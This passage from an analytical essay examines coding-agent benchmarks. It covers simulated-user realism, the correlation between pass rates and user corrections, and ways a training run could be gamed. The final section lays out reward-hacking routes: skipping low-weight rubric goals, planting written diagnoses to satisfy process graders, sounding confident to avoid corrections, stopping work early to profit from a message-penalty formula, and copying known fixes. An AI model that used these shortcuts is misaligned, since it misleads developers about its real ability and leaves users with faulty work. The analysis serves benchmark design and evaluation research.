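The second column shows how inconsistent the agents were. Opus 4.8 passed 52% of tasks on both attempts, so its average of 63% means it passed another 22% only once.

### What seven models can establish

Across the seven models, the pass rate and User Correction have a correlation of −0.92. Models that passed more often generally needed less correction.

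With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.99 to −0.54. Even −0.54 would be a clear negative relationship, but the result depends heavily on MiniMax-2.7. Without that model, the correlation is −0.81 and the interval almost reaches zero. The pattern also reverses slightly in the middle of the table, where the two GLM models needed fewer corrections than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 but passed less often. The seven models aren't fully independent, because two are versions of Claude and two are versions of GLM.

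Part of the correlation is also built into the method, because the rubric's goals and the simulated user's reasons to complain come from the same recording. An agent that ignores one of the user's requirements can therefore lose points and receive a correction for the same mistake. The two measures are consistent with each other, but no real user took part in the replays, so the correlation doesn't show that a low correction count means a satisfied user.

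A correlation across models does not apply to individual sessions. A session may have few corrections because the agent did well or because the simulated user missed a problem.

### How realistic is the simulated user?

Wu and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the simulated user. Four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one recorded and one simulated, and chose the one they thought came from a real person. In 312 judgements, they chose the simulated session 46% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the annotators couldn't reliably tell the difference.

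This shows that the simulated user's messages look plausible, but a benchmark also needs the simulated user to object to the right things. A simulated user can sound human and still approve broken code.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested this more directly in *SWE-WhatIf*, using 89 recorded sessions, 65 of them from SWE-Together. They told one agent to repeat the actions the original user had objected to and another to avoid them. If the simulated user is faithful, the second agent should do better on a score that combines the quality of the work with the number of user messages. With SWE-Together's simulated user, the second agent won 55.6% of comparisons, which could easily be chance. It won 66.3% with their own simulated user, which tracks what the user wants instead of following the recorded messages.

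When an agent departed from the recording, SWE-Together's simulated user often had no suitable message and told the agent to continue. In 96.1% of its replays, it told the agent to continue at least once at a point where the real user had stepped in. That figure counts replays, not turns, so it doesn't show how often the simulated user was passive within a replay. The rival version had faults too. In 52.2% of replays, it asked for work that the real user had never requested.

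Kim and colleagues also compared their own and SWE-Together's rankings of five newer models with Agent Arena's ranking, which is based on real users' sessions. Their ranking agreed more closely with Agent Arena's (0.80 versus 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). With only five models, however, the order of a single pair accounts for that difference.

The usual quality checks can miss faults in a simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced ten faults, such as changing the user's goal or stopping too early. Checks adapted from SWE-Together detected six. They missed a simulated user that favoured one agent enough to change the agents' ranks. The combined score was also higher for simulated users that had instructions to accept broken work.

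Other studies suggest that simulated users are generally too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found them more polite and more likely to ask questions. If SWE-Together's simulated user has the same tendency, its correction counts are too low. Agents whose mistakes are hard to notice would benefit most, which could distort the ranking of models.

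Unlike real users, SWE-Together's simulated user also can't interrupt the agent, see the screen or edit files. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which users change the code during the session, found that agents often handled such changes badly. In 63.3% of failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end.

### What a training run could exploit

Cursor says it tracked CursorBench during training but did not use it as a reward, and Wu and colleagues report no training on SWE-Together. The weaknesses below are therefore mostly inferred from the designs of the two benchmarks.

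Cursor says that the training data for Grok 4.5 accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. It doesn't know how much this raised the model's CursorBench score, and it has removed the data from the training of future models. Private code is less likely than public code to end up in training data, but only if everyone who trains a model keeps it out.

If the grader rewards resemblance to the committed code, a policy could also learn to imitate the habits of Cursor's engineers, or of the models whose code they accepted, instead of finding the best solution. A policy trained with graders that mainly read code could learn to write convincing explanations for faulty changes. Cursor has at least looked for cheating in finished models. According to Anthropic's customer story, Claude Fable 5 scored so well that Cursor's team became suspicious, read its traces, and found real solutions.

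SWE-Together is more exposed to copying because its projects are public. In another benchmark, Jain found agents retrieving known fixes from the web and from project histories. The SWE-Together paper doesn't describe blocking either route. The recorded sessions are also public, so a model trained on them might be able to reproduce the accepted code and predict the user's next request.

A policy could also learn shortcuts from the rubric. With a pass/fail reward, it could learn to skip any goal worth 0.15 or less, as long as it met the rest. With process goals, it could learn to leave a written diagnosis in the project, which the grader might accept as proof that it did the work in the right order. Cursor reports that Composer started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments during training, but doesn't say why.

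Using a simulated user creates a bad incentive whether or not corrections reduce the reward. If only the final code counts, an agent can submit a careless first attempt and learn what the user wants from the corrections. If corrections reduce the reward, the agent can avoid them by sounding confident, because the simulated user relies partly on what the agent reports.

Training with a penalty for user messages could reward unfinished work, as Kim and colleagues' formula illustrates. The formula multiplies the share of goals met by (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1), counting messages after the opening request. If the real user sent five, an agent that meets every goal after five simulated messages scores 1.0, while one that meets only 60% of the goals but receives two messages scores 0.6 × 6/3 = 1.2. Kim and colleagues use the formula only to compare finished models. Wu and colleagues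 leave corrections out of the score, which avoids this incentive but doesn't discourage careless first attempts.
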